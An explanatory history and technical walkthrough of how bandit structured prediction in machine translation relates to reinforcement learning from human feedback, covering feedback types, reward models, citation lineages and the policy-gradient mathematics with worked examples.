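# From bandit structured prediction in language processing to reinforcement learning from human feedback

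## Learning from a score when the correct answer is unknown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. As applied to language models since 2019, it has two stages. Developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgments. Then they adjust the language model until its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. In about 2015, researchers in machine translation and parsing began working on a closely related method called bandit structured prediction. Their systems also learned from a score for an output they had just produced, and never received the correct output. The two groups faced much the same difficulties. Later researchers adopted some of the earlier lessons, rediscovered some independently and reversed others.

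### One sentence, five kinds of feedback

Kreutzer's doctoral thesis at Heidelberg University, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), quotes a German sentence from a TED talk: *Sie greift in ihre Geldbörse und gibt ihm einen Zwanziger.* A translation system produced "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist", while the human translation is "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 20." Most of the errors are easy to explain. *Sie* can mean "she", "they" or, for some things, "it", and *ihre* can mean "her" or "their". *Greifen in* means to reach into something, while the related verb *angreifen* means to attack. A *Zwanziger* is a twenty, here a banknote.

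Someone who wants to improve the system can respond in several ways. All the responses in this table are made up except the reference translation.

| Kind of feedback | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Reference translation | "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 20." |
| Correction | "She reaches into her purse and gives him a twenty." |
| Error marking | Clicks on "It", "attacks", "their", "wallets" and "twist" |
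| Preference | Picks "She grabs her purse and gives him a twenty" over the machine's sentence |
| Rating | 1 out of 5 |

The reference is the most informative of these because it gives a correct translation of the whole sentence. A program can then compare any candidate translation with it, without a person having to read the candidate. The reference is also usually the most expensive, because someone has to write it, usually a professional translator or a skilled bilingual. It is only one of many correct translations, and "gives him a twenty" would do just as well.

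A correction, or post-edit, keeps the usable parts of the machine's sentence and shows which words were wrong and what should have replaced them. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, class post-edits with reference translations as work for people with professional expertise. An error marking shows only which words are wrong. It marks "twist" as an error but leaves the system to find "twenty", and it cannot flag a missing word. Kreutzer timed both methods with ten annotators, most of them students of translation or interpreting, who worked on translations from English into German. Correcting a sentence took them about five times as long as marking its errors, and 42 more clicks and keystrokes. The annotators gave no plain ratings, so the study does not measure how much a developer would save by collecting ratings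 instead of markings.

To give a preference, a person needs to see two translations. The choice ranks them but doesn't show how good either one is. The preferred translation in the table, for example, is still slightly wrong, since the woman reaches into the purse and does not grab it. Kreutzer's raters could also report no preference, which leaves open whether both translations were good or both were bad. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, first presented in 2015, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) estimated that feedback on two outputs takes twice as much effort as feedback on one, and doubted that users would always be willing to give it. They based this estimate on the number of outputs and did not time anyone. Whether people compare more reliably than they rate is a separate question that only studies of raters can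 settle.

A rating is one number for one output. Kreutzer's raters scored each translation from 1 ("Very Bad") to 5 ("Very Good") without seeing a reference. A 1 for the purse sentence penalizes "and gives him a", which is fine, as much as "attacks". With only a rating, the training algorithm has to do all of the credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an output earned the score. But ratings are easy to give. Someone who could not have translated the sentence can still see that attacking a wallet makes no sense. Some feedback can be collected without asking anyone for a rating. In the blog post *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University describes how providers of translation services can take it as approval when a user copies or shares a translation unchanged, and as disapproval when the user edits it.

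### Structured prediction

Translation is an example of structured prediction, the task of predicting an output made of many linked parts, such as a sequence of words, a tree or a graph. A translation system cannot choose each word independently, because once the English sentence opens with "She", the purse should be "her purse".

Each position in a sentence can hold any item in the vocabulary, so the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 30,000 items, about the size Kreutzer used, allows some 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> sequences of ten items. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but no computer can list them all to find the best.

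A score therefore gives much less information than it would in a simpler task. When a spam filter chooses between two labels and the user says "wrong", the other label must be right. The same response to a translation of the "twist" sentence rules out only one of 10<sup>44</sup> candidates. Translation researchers therefore start with a system that has already learned from reference translations in one field, such as parliamentary debates, and use scores to adapt it to another, such as news commentary or talks.

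The same problem is more severe in semantic parsing, which turns a question in ordinary language into a formal database query. Few of the people who ask the questions could write the queries, and hiring experts to write them is expensive. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018) suggests having a program fill in a form from the system's query, so that the user only has to check whether the entries fit the question.

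### Where the word "bandit" comes from

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of these machines without knowing which one pays best. Each pull reveals what that machine pays that time, and nothing about the others. The gambler has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that may be better (exploration). Sokolov and colleagues trace the formal study of such problems to Herbert Robbins in 1952 and give online advertising as a modern case. A website shows one advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks, but it cannot record whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

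In translation, each possible output corresponds to one slot machine. Bandit feedback is a score for the one output the user saw, with no correct answer and no scores for the alternatives. With full information, by contrast, the training program has the correct output and can score any candidate. For the purse sentence, a program with the reference translation can score the "twist" version and a thousand others, but a program with only a user's rating has a score of 1 for the "twist" version and none for any other translation.

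Riezler compares this with the training of human translators. A teacher occasionally writes out an example translation but usually tells students only how well they did, so they have to improve without knowing how another attempt would have fared. Learning this way is harder, and Sokolov and colleagues warn readers not to expect gains over training on correct outputs. They are interested in cases where nobody can supply a correct output, such as the live translation of a lecture, where a listener has time for a quick verdict at most.

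### BLEU, ROUGE and the simulated user

Researchers cannot ask people to judge every output of every experiment, so they rely heavily on automatic scores. The usual one in translation is BLEU, which dates from 2002. It measures how many of the words and short runs of words in the machine's output also occur in a human reference translation. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the "twist" sentence has nine words, and three of them ("and", "him", "a") occur in the reference. One of its eight two-word runs, "him a", also occurs there, but none of its three-word or four-word runs does. BLEU combines the four proportions using a kind of average that is zero if any of them is zero. Its inventors designed it for whole test sets, where this seldom matters. It matters a great deal for single sentences, so researchers scoring those replace the zeros with small positive numbers. BLEU also penalises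 outputs that are too short, since a system could otherwise score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE is the corresponding family of scores for summaries. Its basic form instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output, on the reasoning that a good summary should cover the important points. By this measure, the "twist" sentence contains three of the reference's ten words.

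Both scores measure similarity to a particular text, which is only loosely related to correctness. "She reaches into her purse and gives him a twenty" is a correct translation and shares eight of its ten words with the reference. "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 10" shares nine and gets a higher BLEU score, although it states half the correct amount.

Researchers can also use BLEU to simulate a user. They hide the reference translations from the system, score each of its translations against the hidden reference, and return only the score. The training algorithm would use a person's score in the same way. Sokolov and colleagues used this design, which they describe as standard in research on bandit learning. Other researchers of the same period also used BLEU as a reward, but without hiding the references. Kreutzer explains that they wanted to repair weaknesses of ordinary training.

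Unlike real users, a simulated user costs nothing and always gives the same translation the same score. When BLEU is used both to simulate the user's scores and to measure success, the experiment can show that a system learns from a single number per output, but not whether readers would like the result.

### The two training loops

The 2015 procedure has four steps, which repeat for as long as sentences and scores keep coming:

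1. The system receives a sentence to translate.
2. It samples one translation from its own probability distribution, so that likely translations come up often and unlikely ones occasionally.
3. A user, real or simulated, returns a score for that translation.
4. The training algorithm uses the score to update the system's parameters.

Sampling deals with the gambler's dilemma. The user sees a variety of translations until the system concentrates its probability on a few, which it then shows most often. Sokolov and colleagues applied the loop to a system that re-ranked lists of 5,000 ready-made candidates, and Kreutzer and colleagues extended it to neural networks that generate translations word by word.

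In the RLHF procedure for language models, people do their part before most of the training begins:

1. The language model samples two or more outputs for each of many inputs.
2. People say which output they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these preferences, so that it gives preferred outputs the higher scores.
4. The language model, now called the policy, samples new outputs; the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to raise the scores.

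Step 4 contains the whole 2015 loop, with a reward model in place of the user. Developers can now get as many scores as they want from a limited number of human judgments. The reward model can also score several outputs for the same input, so the feedback is no longer strictly bandit feedback. But the reward model only estimates how people would have judged an output, and the policy learns from the model's wrong scores as readily as from its correct ones. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's.

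Reward models appear in both bodies of work. Kreutzer fitted what she calls a reward estimator to human judgments of 800 translations, once with ratings and once with preferences, and then trained a translation system against it. Riezler's reasoning is that predicting how people will judge a translation is arguably easier than learning to translate, so it makes sense to solve that problem first. Translation researchers also worked on a third arrangement, offline learning from logs. Companies are reluctant to let a live system change after every click, so they record outputs and scores and train a later version on that data.

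### Noise, cost and the wrong target

In all of these arrangements, it matters how noisy the scores are and what is needed to collect them. One reader may give the "twist" sentence a 1 while another gives it a 2 for the four words that came out right, and the first reader may be more generous a week later. This kind of noise tends to average out, but only over many ratings. Each rating takes time, money and expertise, and also requires patience from users, who have to look at poor outputs while the system explores.

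The third question is whether the score measures what people want, and more data may not help with this. A thousand readers with no German would probably all give five stars to "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 10", and BLEU makes a similar mistake for a different reason. Researchers call such a score a proxy score, because the system optimises it in place of the quality that people want. Over-optimisation occurs when training continues to raise the proxy while that quality falls. The problem is harder in translation because, as Riezler points out, translation quality is not a well-defined function. A sentence has many correct translations, and people judge them differently.

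Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Citations and the papers' own accounts show whose work researchers said they were building on, and the mathematics shows where two methods compute the same thing under different names. Simulated users let researchers set the amount of noise. Control experiments replace the real score with a random or constant one to check that the score is responsible for the improvement. Tests of proxy scores compare the optimised score with people's opinions of the outputs, and rater studies measure how far people agree with one another and with themselves. Commercial systems provide evidence from users who are busy with something else and have no particular reason to give careful feedback.

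## What the papers say about who built on whom

Before 2019, two groups of researchers trained systems on people's scores and choices. One worked on language, mostly parsing and translation, and the other on agents, which are programs that act step by step in a game or simulated world. OpenAI's first RLHF papers cite both groups but don't credit any part of their method to the bandit papers on translation.

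### From executable queries to bandit feedback

The work in language processing began with semantic parsers. In 2010 James Clarke and colleagues trained a parser using feedback on whether its database queries returned the right answer, without giving it any correct queries. Two of those colleagues, Dan Goldwasser and Dan Roth, published a related algorithm in 2013, which Sokolov and colleagues describe in their related work section. If the database could execute a parse, the algorithm treated that parse as correct and trained on it in the usual way. In 2014 Riezler and other co-authors applied the idea to translation. Their system translated a question, a parser turned the translation into a database query, and if the query ran, the translation was used as a reference. In the same year, Saluja and Zhang trained a translation system on yes-or-no feedback.

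Goldwasser and Roth's algorithm needs successes, because only a parse that runs can be used in place of the correct one. The 2015 Heidelberg algorithm never treats an output as a reference. It uses the score directly, making larger updates for worse scores and no update for a translation with a perfect score.

Sokolov and colleagues also drew on translation research and optimisation theory. Translation researchers who had reference translations already trained systems to minimise the expected loss, which is the average error over the outputs a system might produce. Sokolov and colleagues set out to "banditize" this objective. Their convergence proof relies on a 1973 result by Polyak and Tsypkin about optimisation with noisy gradients. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system passes through a sequence of states and collects rewards, as a neighbouring approach, and they note that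 its theory goes back to the same result. Their review of related work includes no one who had trained an agent on a person's feedback.

Two years later, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) used a different name, opening the abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* by calling translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Learning from people was their aim, but they imitated human raters by distorting BLEU scores instead of using real ones. They credit bandit structured prediction to both Sokolov and colleagues and a 2015 paper by Kai-Wei Chang, Daumé and others. Sokolov and colleagues had also cited Chang's paper, but as an example of reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues consider the Heidelberg paper on neural networks, also from 2017, the closest work on bandit translation to their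 own. The two main advances they claim over it are a more recent learning algorithm and a way of simulating noisy raters.

### Agents trained by people

Researchers have trained agents on human feedback since at least 2001. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several early methods. The best known is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. A person watches the agent and scores its actions, and the agent learns to predict the scores. According to the survey, TAMER treats each score as a judgment of how good the action is in the long run, not just its immediate effect.

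In 2011 two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people say which of two behaviours is better instead of assigning numbers, and the algorithm infers the goal from their choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied this approach to large neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way.

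Nguyen and colleagues knew some of the research on agents. They mention systems that learned from people to control robots by voice or to operate devices by muscle signals. When they model raters who are too harsh or too encouraging, they also cite studies of how people teach agents. But they discuss neither TAMER nor the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which came out the same year.

The first borrowing the papers document between the two lines went from research on agents to translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had students judge 800 translations, then followed Christiano and colleagues in fitting a reward estimator to the students' preferences. Both groups assume that the probability of preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their rewards,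 a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For the ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues used ordinary regression, which required nothing from the agent papers.

They also explain how their study differs from the earlier ones. TAMER and the system of Christiano and colleagues collect feedback while the agent is learning, whereas the translation system learned from a log of judgments people had already given. None of the agent researchers they cite had systematically examined how reliable the feedback was or how unreliable feedback affected the trained system.

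### Riezler's distinction

Riezler made the distinction more sharply in a July 2019 blog post for Heidelberg University. He says that Knox and Stone, Christiano and colleagues, and a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues used human knowledge to reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn. In his own setting, human feedback is the only reward. Developers train a translation system on references and hand it over to a user, and from then on it can improve only through that user's reactions. A program learning a game, by contrast, can play any number of rounds and get an accurate score for each. Earlier researchers had considered human teachers a help, but Riezler also traces many of the difficulties to them, because their feedback can be ambiguous, misdirected or sparse.

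This contrast fits some of the agent papers better than others. Knox and Stone can fairly be said to have sought speed, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe preference-based reinforcement learning as a way of finding out what the goal is. Christiano and colleagues taught the agent the backflip using people's choices as the only source of reward.

The contrast largely disappeared later in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues begin the introduction to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) by saying they want to apply reinforcement learning to tasks "defined only by human judgment". Their main examples were summaries and continuations of stories, which, like translations, have no built-in score. By Riezler's criterion, RLHF for language models belongs with bandit translation. The two settings still differed in who gave the feedback. Riezler had in mind a user who sees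 one translation and is busy with other things, whereas Ziegler and colleagues paid labellers, through Scale AI, to choose the best of four outputs.

### How OpenAI's researchers describe their sources

Ziegler and colleagues introduce their work as a continuation of reward learning for agents. Three of them, Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper. The group then cites what it calls a long literature on reinforcement learning for language, and gives each translation paper a few words. They write that Nguyen and colleagues "used RL on BLEU" with error models that approximate human behaviour. They list "Kreutzer et al. (2018)" among the experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, and describe it as "off-policy reward learning for translation". ("Off-policy" means that the system learns from outputs that another version of it produced.) Two Heidelberg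 papers from 2018 fit this citation. One is the study with 800 translations, and the other, co-written with Khadivi and Matusov, uses feedback from an e-commerce site. "Reward learning" fits the first better.

Later in the paper, Ziegler and colleagues name the work their method builds on. They follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose between outputs. They follow Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on generated music in 2017 and on dialogue in 2019, in using a KL penalty. They name no translation paper for any step of the procedure.

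Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers had only recently combined reward learning with modern deep learning, and had applied it only to "relatively simple simulated environments". That is hard to reconcile with work they cite from 2018, in which Kreutzer and colleagues fitted a neural reward estimator to human judgments and used it to improve a neural translation system. Ziegler and colleagues also explain in a footnote that they asked for comparisons because people in their early experiments found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained numbers. They cite no one on this point, although the Heidelberg study had compared the two kinds of feedback and its results favoured ratings.

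A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave a different account in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They say that they follow Ziegler and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and others, who had trained a summarisation system on a reward model fitted to human ratings. They list translation, semantic parsing, dialogue and story generation as other domains in which researchers had used human feedback as a reward. They now describe work on agents in simulated environments only as "a related line of research". For reward modelling, they credit learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains search engines to put the most relevant results first. Six of the nine authors had also written the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, where they credited a different source for reward modelling.

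Both accounts can be true. Researchers in learning to rank had long fitted models to people's judgments and clicks, and Christiano and colleagues had shown how to train an agent on such a model. Sokolov and colleagues at Heidelberg also drew on search engine research. For comparison with their own method, they adapted the "dueling bandits" algorithm, which Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims had designed in 2009 to tune search engines by comparing two versions at a time.

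The strongest acknowledgment is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF from simulated robots and Atari games to summarisation. They say that similar work in other domains influenced this research, citing Kreutzer for translation and *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* for semantic parsing. They don't say what that influence was.

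### The ingredients of RLHF

The table below lists the main parts of the method, the sources that the OpenAI researchers name for each, and the nearest earlier equivalent in the bandit papers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It limits each update to the policy so that a single batch of scores cannot change it too much.

| Ingredient | Source the OpenAI researchers name | Earlier use in the bandit papers |
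|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Research on agents, including Christiano and colleagues (Ziegler and colleagues); learning to rank (Stiennon and colleagues) | Reward estimator fitted to judgments of 800 translations (Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018) |
| Comparison loss | Christiano and colleagues, for the choice between outputs; learning to rank | Used in 2018, also after Christiano and colleagues |
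| KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues | None |
| PPO | Schulman and colleagues | None; Heidelberg used REINFORCE, and Nguyen and colleagues used advantage actor-critic |
| Pretrained start | Research on pretrained language models, including GPT-2 | Systems first trained on reference translations |
| Batched labelling | None; Stiennon and colleagues present it as their own change | One log of judgments, collected before training (2018) |

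Before Ziegler and colleagues published, the bandit researchers had a reward model, a comparison loss, a trained starting point and a fixed batch of human judgments, but not the KL penalty or PPO. All the algorithms in the PPO row belong to the policy-gradient family, so PPO differs from the earlier algorithms only in degree.

All three groups started reinforcement learning from a trained model, but the earlier training differed. The "good-but-not-great" systems that Nguyen and colleagues describe had already learned the task itself from reference translations. Ziegler and colleagues started their summarisation policy from GPT-2, a general language model with 774 million parameters, trained to predict web text. Stiennon and colleagues added a round of training on human-written summaries before the reinforcement learning, which brought their procedure closer to that of the translation researchers.

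The groups also had different reasons for labelling in batches. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to imitate the way companies learn from logs. Ziegler and colleagues tried both online and offline labelling. In the online version, they kept collecting choices while the policy trained, and refitted the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, the reward model saw only outputs of the original language model. Labellers preferred the online version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the offline version did as well on the style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues then moved to large batches, alternating between labelling and retraining, because they were worried about the quality of the labels. Labellers in Ziegler's project had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Going by their explanations, neither Ziegler's group nor Stiennon's took the idea from the Heidelberg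 log.

Kreutzer and colleagues lowered the temperature at which their translation system sampled, rather than using a KL penalty, because a reward estimator is unreliable for outputs unlike those it was trained on. At a lower temperature, the system mostly produced translations to which it already assigned high probability. This was meant to keep it from straying "far outside the training domain of the reward estimator". Ziegler and colleagues give almost the same reason for the KL penalty, which they say prevents the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. A low temperature restricts what the current system samples but, unlike the KL penalty, does not pull the system back towards its starting point if training gradually changes it.

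### What the citations leave open

This could be influence without a citation, but more likely two groups met the same problem and dealt with it separately. Anyone who trains a system on an imperfect reward model has a reason to keep the system close to familiar outputs, so similar methods here are weak evidence of borrowing.

A citation is weak evidence that one paper built on another. Authors add references to show that they know the field or because a reviewer asked for them, often after finishing the experiments. Stiennon and colleagues cite two translation papers as examples of human feedback used as a reward. One of them, by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, belongs only in the list of work that optimises BLEU, where it appears again three sentences later. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, Bahdanau's system had access to reference translations during training, and nobody rated its outputs.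 Because of this error, the two citations hardly show that Stiennon and colleagues had studied the bandit papers closely.

Ryan Lowe, one of Bahdanau's co-authors on the same paper, later worked at OpenAI and is also an author of the 2020 summarisation paper. So at least one member of the summarisation team had first-hand experience of reinforcement learning for translation. He could have passed on practical lessons in conversation, which no reference list would record.

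Kreutzer, who came from the bandit line, also took part directly in research on RLHF. She co-wrote *Back to Basics* (2024) with Arash Ahmadian and others. The paper argues that simpler algorithms in the style of REINFORCE can replace PPO in RLHF. The author list doesn't show who proposed the idea, and others could have reached it without any experience of translation. But her co-authorship is better evidence of contact between the two lines than a citation in a list of other domains.

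### How later histories tell the story

Surveys and textbooks reach many more readers than the related-work sections of old papers, and they differ in what they include. Kaufmann and colleagues tell the history almost entirely through work on agents and trace modern RLHF to the preference-based reinforcement learning of 2011. They date the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022 and note that Christiano and colleagues, whom people now cite as founders, had called their method preference-based reinforcement learning. The term may well be that recent in its present sense, but the phrase already appears in the 2017 abstract by Nguyen and colleagues.

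Their definition of RLHF is broad enough for bandit translation, since it covers numerical scores as well as comparisons. But their survey concentrates on reward models that learn interactively and online, and mainly on applications in control, such as robots and games. Kreutzer and colleagues expressly described their 2018 setting as not interactive. The survey's focus is a good reason to leave them out of its section on origins, so their absence there is weak evidence about their importance for language models.

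In *Bridging the Gap*, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, some of whom worked at the translation company Unbabel, survey human feedback in text generation and give translation a prominent place. They use "Kreutzer et al. (2018)" as an example of numerical feedback and of reinforcement learning, and count such work as RLHF. But they class it among the methods that use feedback directly, without a model of the feedback, which is right for the e-commerce paper and wrong for the study with 800 translations. They cite 2019 work by Böhm and by Ziegler for feedback models built to improve text generation. Readers will learn that translation researchers used human scores early, but could easily miss that those researchers also had a reward model in 2018. Fernandes and colleagues also write that Ziegler and colleagues introduced the KL term, although Ziegler and colleagues themselves credit Jaques.

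The best-known textbook on the subject is by Nathan Lambert, who has worked on openly released language models such as Tülu and Olmo. His chapter *A Tiny History of RLHF* divides the history into three eras and is not meant as a comprehensive review. His lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), give a shorter version that goes from TAMER to Christiano and colleagues and then to Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper he calls the "first RLHF on language models".

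Whether that is correct depends on what counts as a language model. A neural translation system also assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and Kreutzer and colleagues had trained one against a reward model a year earlier. Ziegler and colleagues instead started from a general-purpose pretrained model, which is what most people now mean by "language model". When Lambert compares RLHF with classical reinforcement learning, he uses the older term "bandit-style" for RLHF's reward, because the policy receives one score for a whole response. However, his outline of the history includes none of the papers on bandit translation.

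## What the mathematics shares and where it differs

Lambert's term "bandit-style" is fairly exact. In 2015, Sokolov and colleagues updated a translation system with a policy gradient, which changes the probability of a sampled output according to its score. RLHF uses the same kind of update to optimize a different objective.

### The expected loss

Write x for a sentence to translate, y for a translation and Δ(y) for its loss, a number from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless). The system gives each translation a probability p<sub>w</sub>(y|x), where w stands for its adjustable weights. Sokolov and colleagues set out to minimise the expected loss:

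J(w) = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) Δ(y)

This is the average loss users would report if the system kept sampling translations of the sentences they sent. Because the loss comes from the user and not from a reference translation, several translations can have a loss of zero.

Nobody can compute the inner sum, because the user scores only one of the translations in it. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this lets us write the gradient of J as an average over the system's own samples:

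∇J(w) = E[ Δ(y) ∇ log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight, and E for the average. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of this average, meaning that the errors cancel over many samples. The system therefore samples one translation ỹ, asks for its loss, and takes a small step of size γ:

w ← w − γ Δ(ỹ) ∇ log p<sub>w</sub>(ỹ|x)

This is the REINFORCE update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, with the loss as a negative reward.

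The 2015 formula looks different because the translation system was log-linear. A log-linear model describes each translation by a list of numerical features φ(x,y), such as a fluency score. It multiplies the features by the weights and converts the totals into probabilities, p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) = exp(w·φ(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. The logarithm is w·φ(x,y) − log Z(x), and the gradient of log Z(x) is the average feature list over all translations. So ∇ log p<sub>w</sub>(ỹ|x) = φ(x,ỹ) − E[φ(x,y)], and REINFORCE becomes

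w ← w − γ Δ(ỹ) (φ(x,ỹ) − E[φ(x,y)])

which is the update in the 2015 algorithm. A neural network has no fixed feature list, but standard software computes ∇ log p<sub>w</sub> for it directly, so the general form still applies.

### One update by hand

Suppose the system has three candidates for the purse sentence, with one weight for each. It samples "She grabs her purse", and the user scores it 0.5 out of 1. The user never sees the other two, which would have scored 1.0 and 0.1.

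For the sampled candidate, ∇ log p is 1 minus its probability, or 0.7. For the others, it is the negative of their probabilities, −0.2 and −0.5. The table shows the probabilities after one step with γ = 1, for three ways of using the score. All the numbers are made up, and the probabilities are rounded.

| Candidate | Score | Before | After, score as reward | After, score as loss | After, with baseline |
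|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She reaches into her purse and gives him a twenty" | 1.0 | 20% | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| "She grabs her purse and gives him a twenty" (sampled) | 0.5 | 30% | 43% | 20% | 32% |
| "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist" | 0.1 | 50% | 39% | 60% | 48% |

Using the score as a reward multiplies the slopes by 0.5, which makes the sampled translation more likely. The 2015 algorithm instead uses a loss of 1 − 0.5, which multiplies the slopes by −0.5 and makes the sampled translation less likely. Most of the lost probability goes to the "twist" sentence, which is much worse. A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward. The best simple choice is the average reward, here 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The multiplier is then 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the sampled translation, which is slightly better than average, becomes slightly more likely.

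The three versions give different updates for this sample but the same update on average. If we weight the update for each possible sample by its probability and add them up, all three give +0.12, +0.03 and −0.15 for the three weights. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which output the system sampled, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so their slopes add up to 0.

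The total variance of the update around that average does change, from about 0.22 with the raw reward to 0.17 with the loss and 0.05 with the baseline. Using the loss is equivalent to using the reward with a baseline of 1, since −Δ = reward − 1. A baseline of 1 suits a system whose translations are nearly all good, but here it leads to large updates whenever the system samples a poor one.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

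Single updates can go the wrong way, so Sokolov and colleagues needed to show that the process still gets somewhere. The theorem by Polyak and Tsypkin covers any procedure that repeatedly subtracts a step γ<sub>t</sub>s<sub>t</sub> from the weights, on these conditions:

- The loss J has a lower limit, and its gradient does not change abruptly.
- On average, the direction s<sub>t</sub> does not point against the true gradient: ∇J · E[s<sub>t</sub>] ≥ 0. Such a direction is called a pseudogradient.
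- The average squared length of s<sub>t</sub> is finite.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this.

The bandit update meets the second condition because its average is the gradient itself. It meets the third if every feature vector has length at most R, since the update's average squared length is then at most 4R<sup>2</sup>.

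Under these conditions, J converges with probability 1 to its value at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Since J averages over all the sentences users might send, the result also applies to new sentences if they come from the same source.

But a critical point may be a poor local minimum, and the expected loss based on BLEU is highly non-convex, so it can have many of them. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and it doesn't protect against a misleading score, since the system converges just as reliably when it is optimizing the wrong loss.

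### The pairwise objective

The 2015 algorithm needed far more feedback than real users would give, so in 2016 the Heidelberg researchers published two papers on speeding up learning. *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, by Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, compared the 2015 algorithm with two new ones.

One new algorithm minimises a cross-entropy objective, which is convex and so has no poor local minima. It divides the score of each sampled output by the output's probability. The other samples two outputs and learns from which one the user prefers. The probability of showing the pair (y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) is proportional to exp(w·(φ(x,y<sub>1</sub>) − φ(x,y<sub>2</sub>))). In practice, y<sub>1</sub> comes from the current model and y<sub>2</sub> from the same model with the sign of every weight reversed, so y<sub>2</sub> tends to be an output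 that the current model scores low. When the user prefers y<sub>2</sub>, the update corrects a serious ranking error in the model.

Theory favoured the convex objective. The number of iterations needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε for cross-entropy and as 1/ε<sup>2</sup> for the other two, although the two bounds measure the error differently. The results with simulated feedback were different:

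| Task | Expected loss (2015) | Pairwise | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 2.0 million | 0.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Handwriting recognition | 14.4 million | 9.3 million | 37.9 million |
| Marking noun phrases | 7.5 million | 4.7 million | 5.9 million |
| Translation, re-ranking fixed lists | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Translation, with a new search after each update | 370,000 | 115,000 | 281,000 |

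The numbers are how many iterations the system took to reach its best performance on held-out data. The pairwise algorithm was fastest or tied for fastest on every task.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, looked for the reason in the constants that such bounds leave out, one of which is the variance of the update. For translation they measured a variance of about 35 for cross-entropy, 0.0003 for expected loss and 0.00004 for yes-or-no comparisons. The cross-entropy updates vary so much because they involve dividing by small probabilities. But low variance cannot be the whole explanation, because for noun phrases the pairwise version that converged fastest had a higher variance than expected loss, 0.03 against 0.01.

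### Why two scores help and what they cost

A score of 0.5 reflects the quality of the translation, the difficulty of the sentence, and the strictness of the rater. If the same rater scores two translations of the same sentence, subtracting one score from the other removes what the two scores have in common. Subtracting a baseline has a similar effect, but requires estimating the common part from other data.

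The advantage of two observations over one is largest for methods that treat the system as a black box, like the dueling bandits algorithm from search engine research. These methods change the weights slightly in a random direction and observe the loss. To estimate a slope from one observation, they divide the whole loss by the size of the change, so the estimate grows without limit as the change shrinks. With two observations, they divide the difference in loss, which shrinks along with the change. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2010 that two observations are enough to learn nearly as fast as with full information.

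Because black-box methods do not use ∇ log p, their bound for the non-convex case grows with the number of weights, and the translation model had about 200,000 active features. The pairwise bandit algorithm uses ∇ log p, and its bound does not depend on the number of weights.

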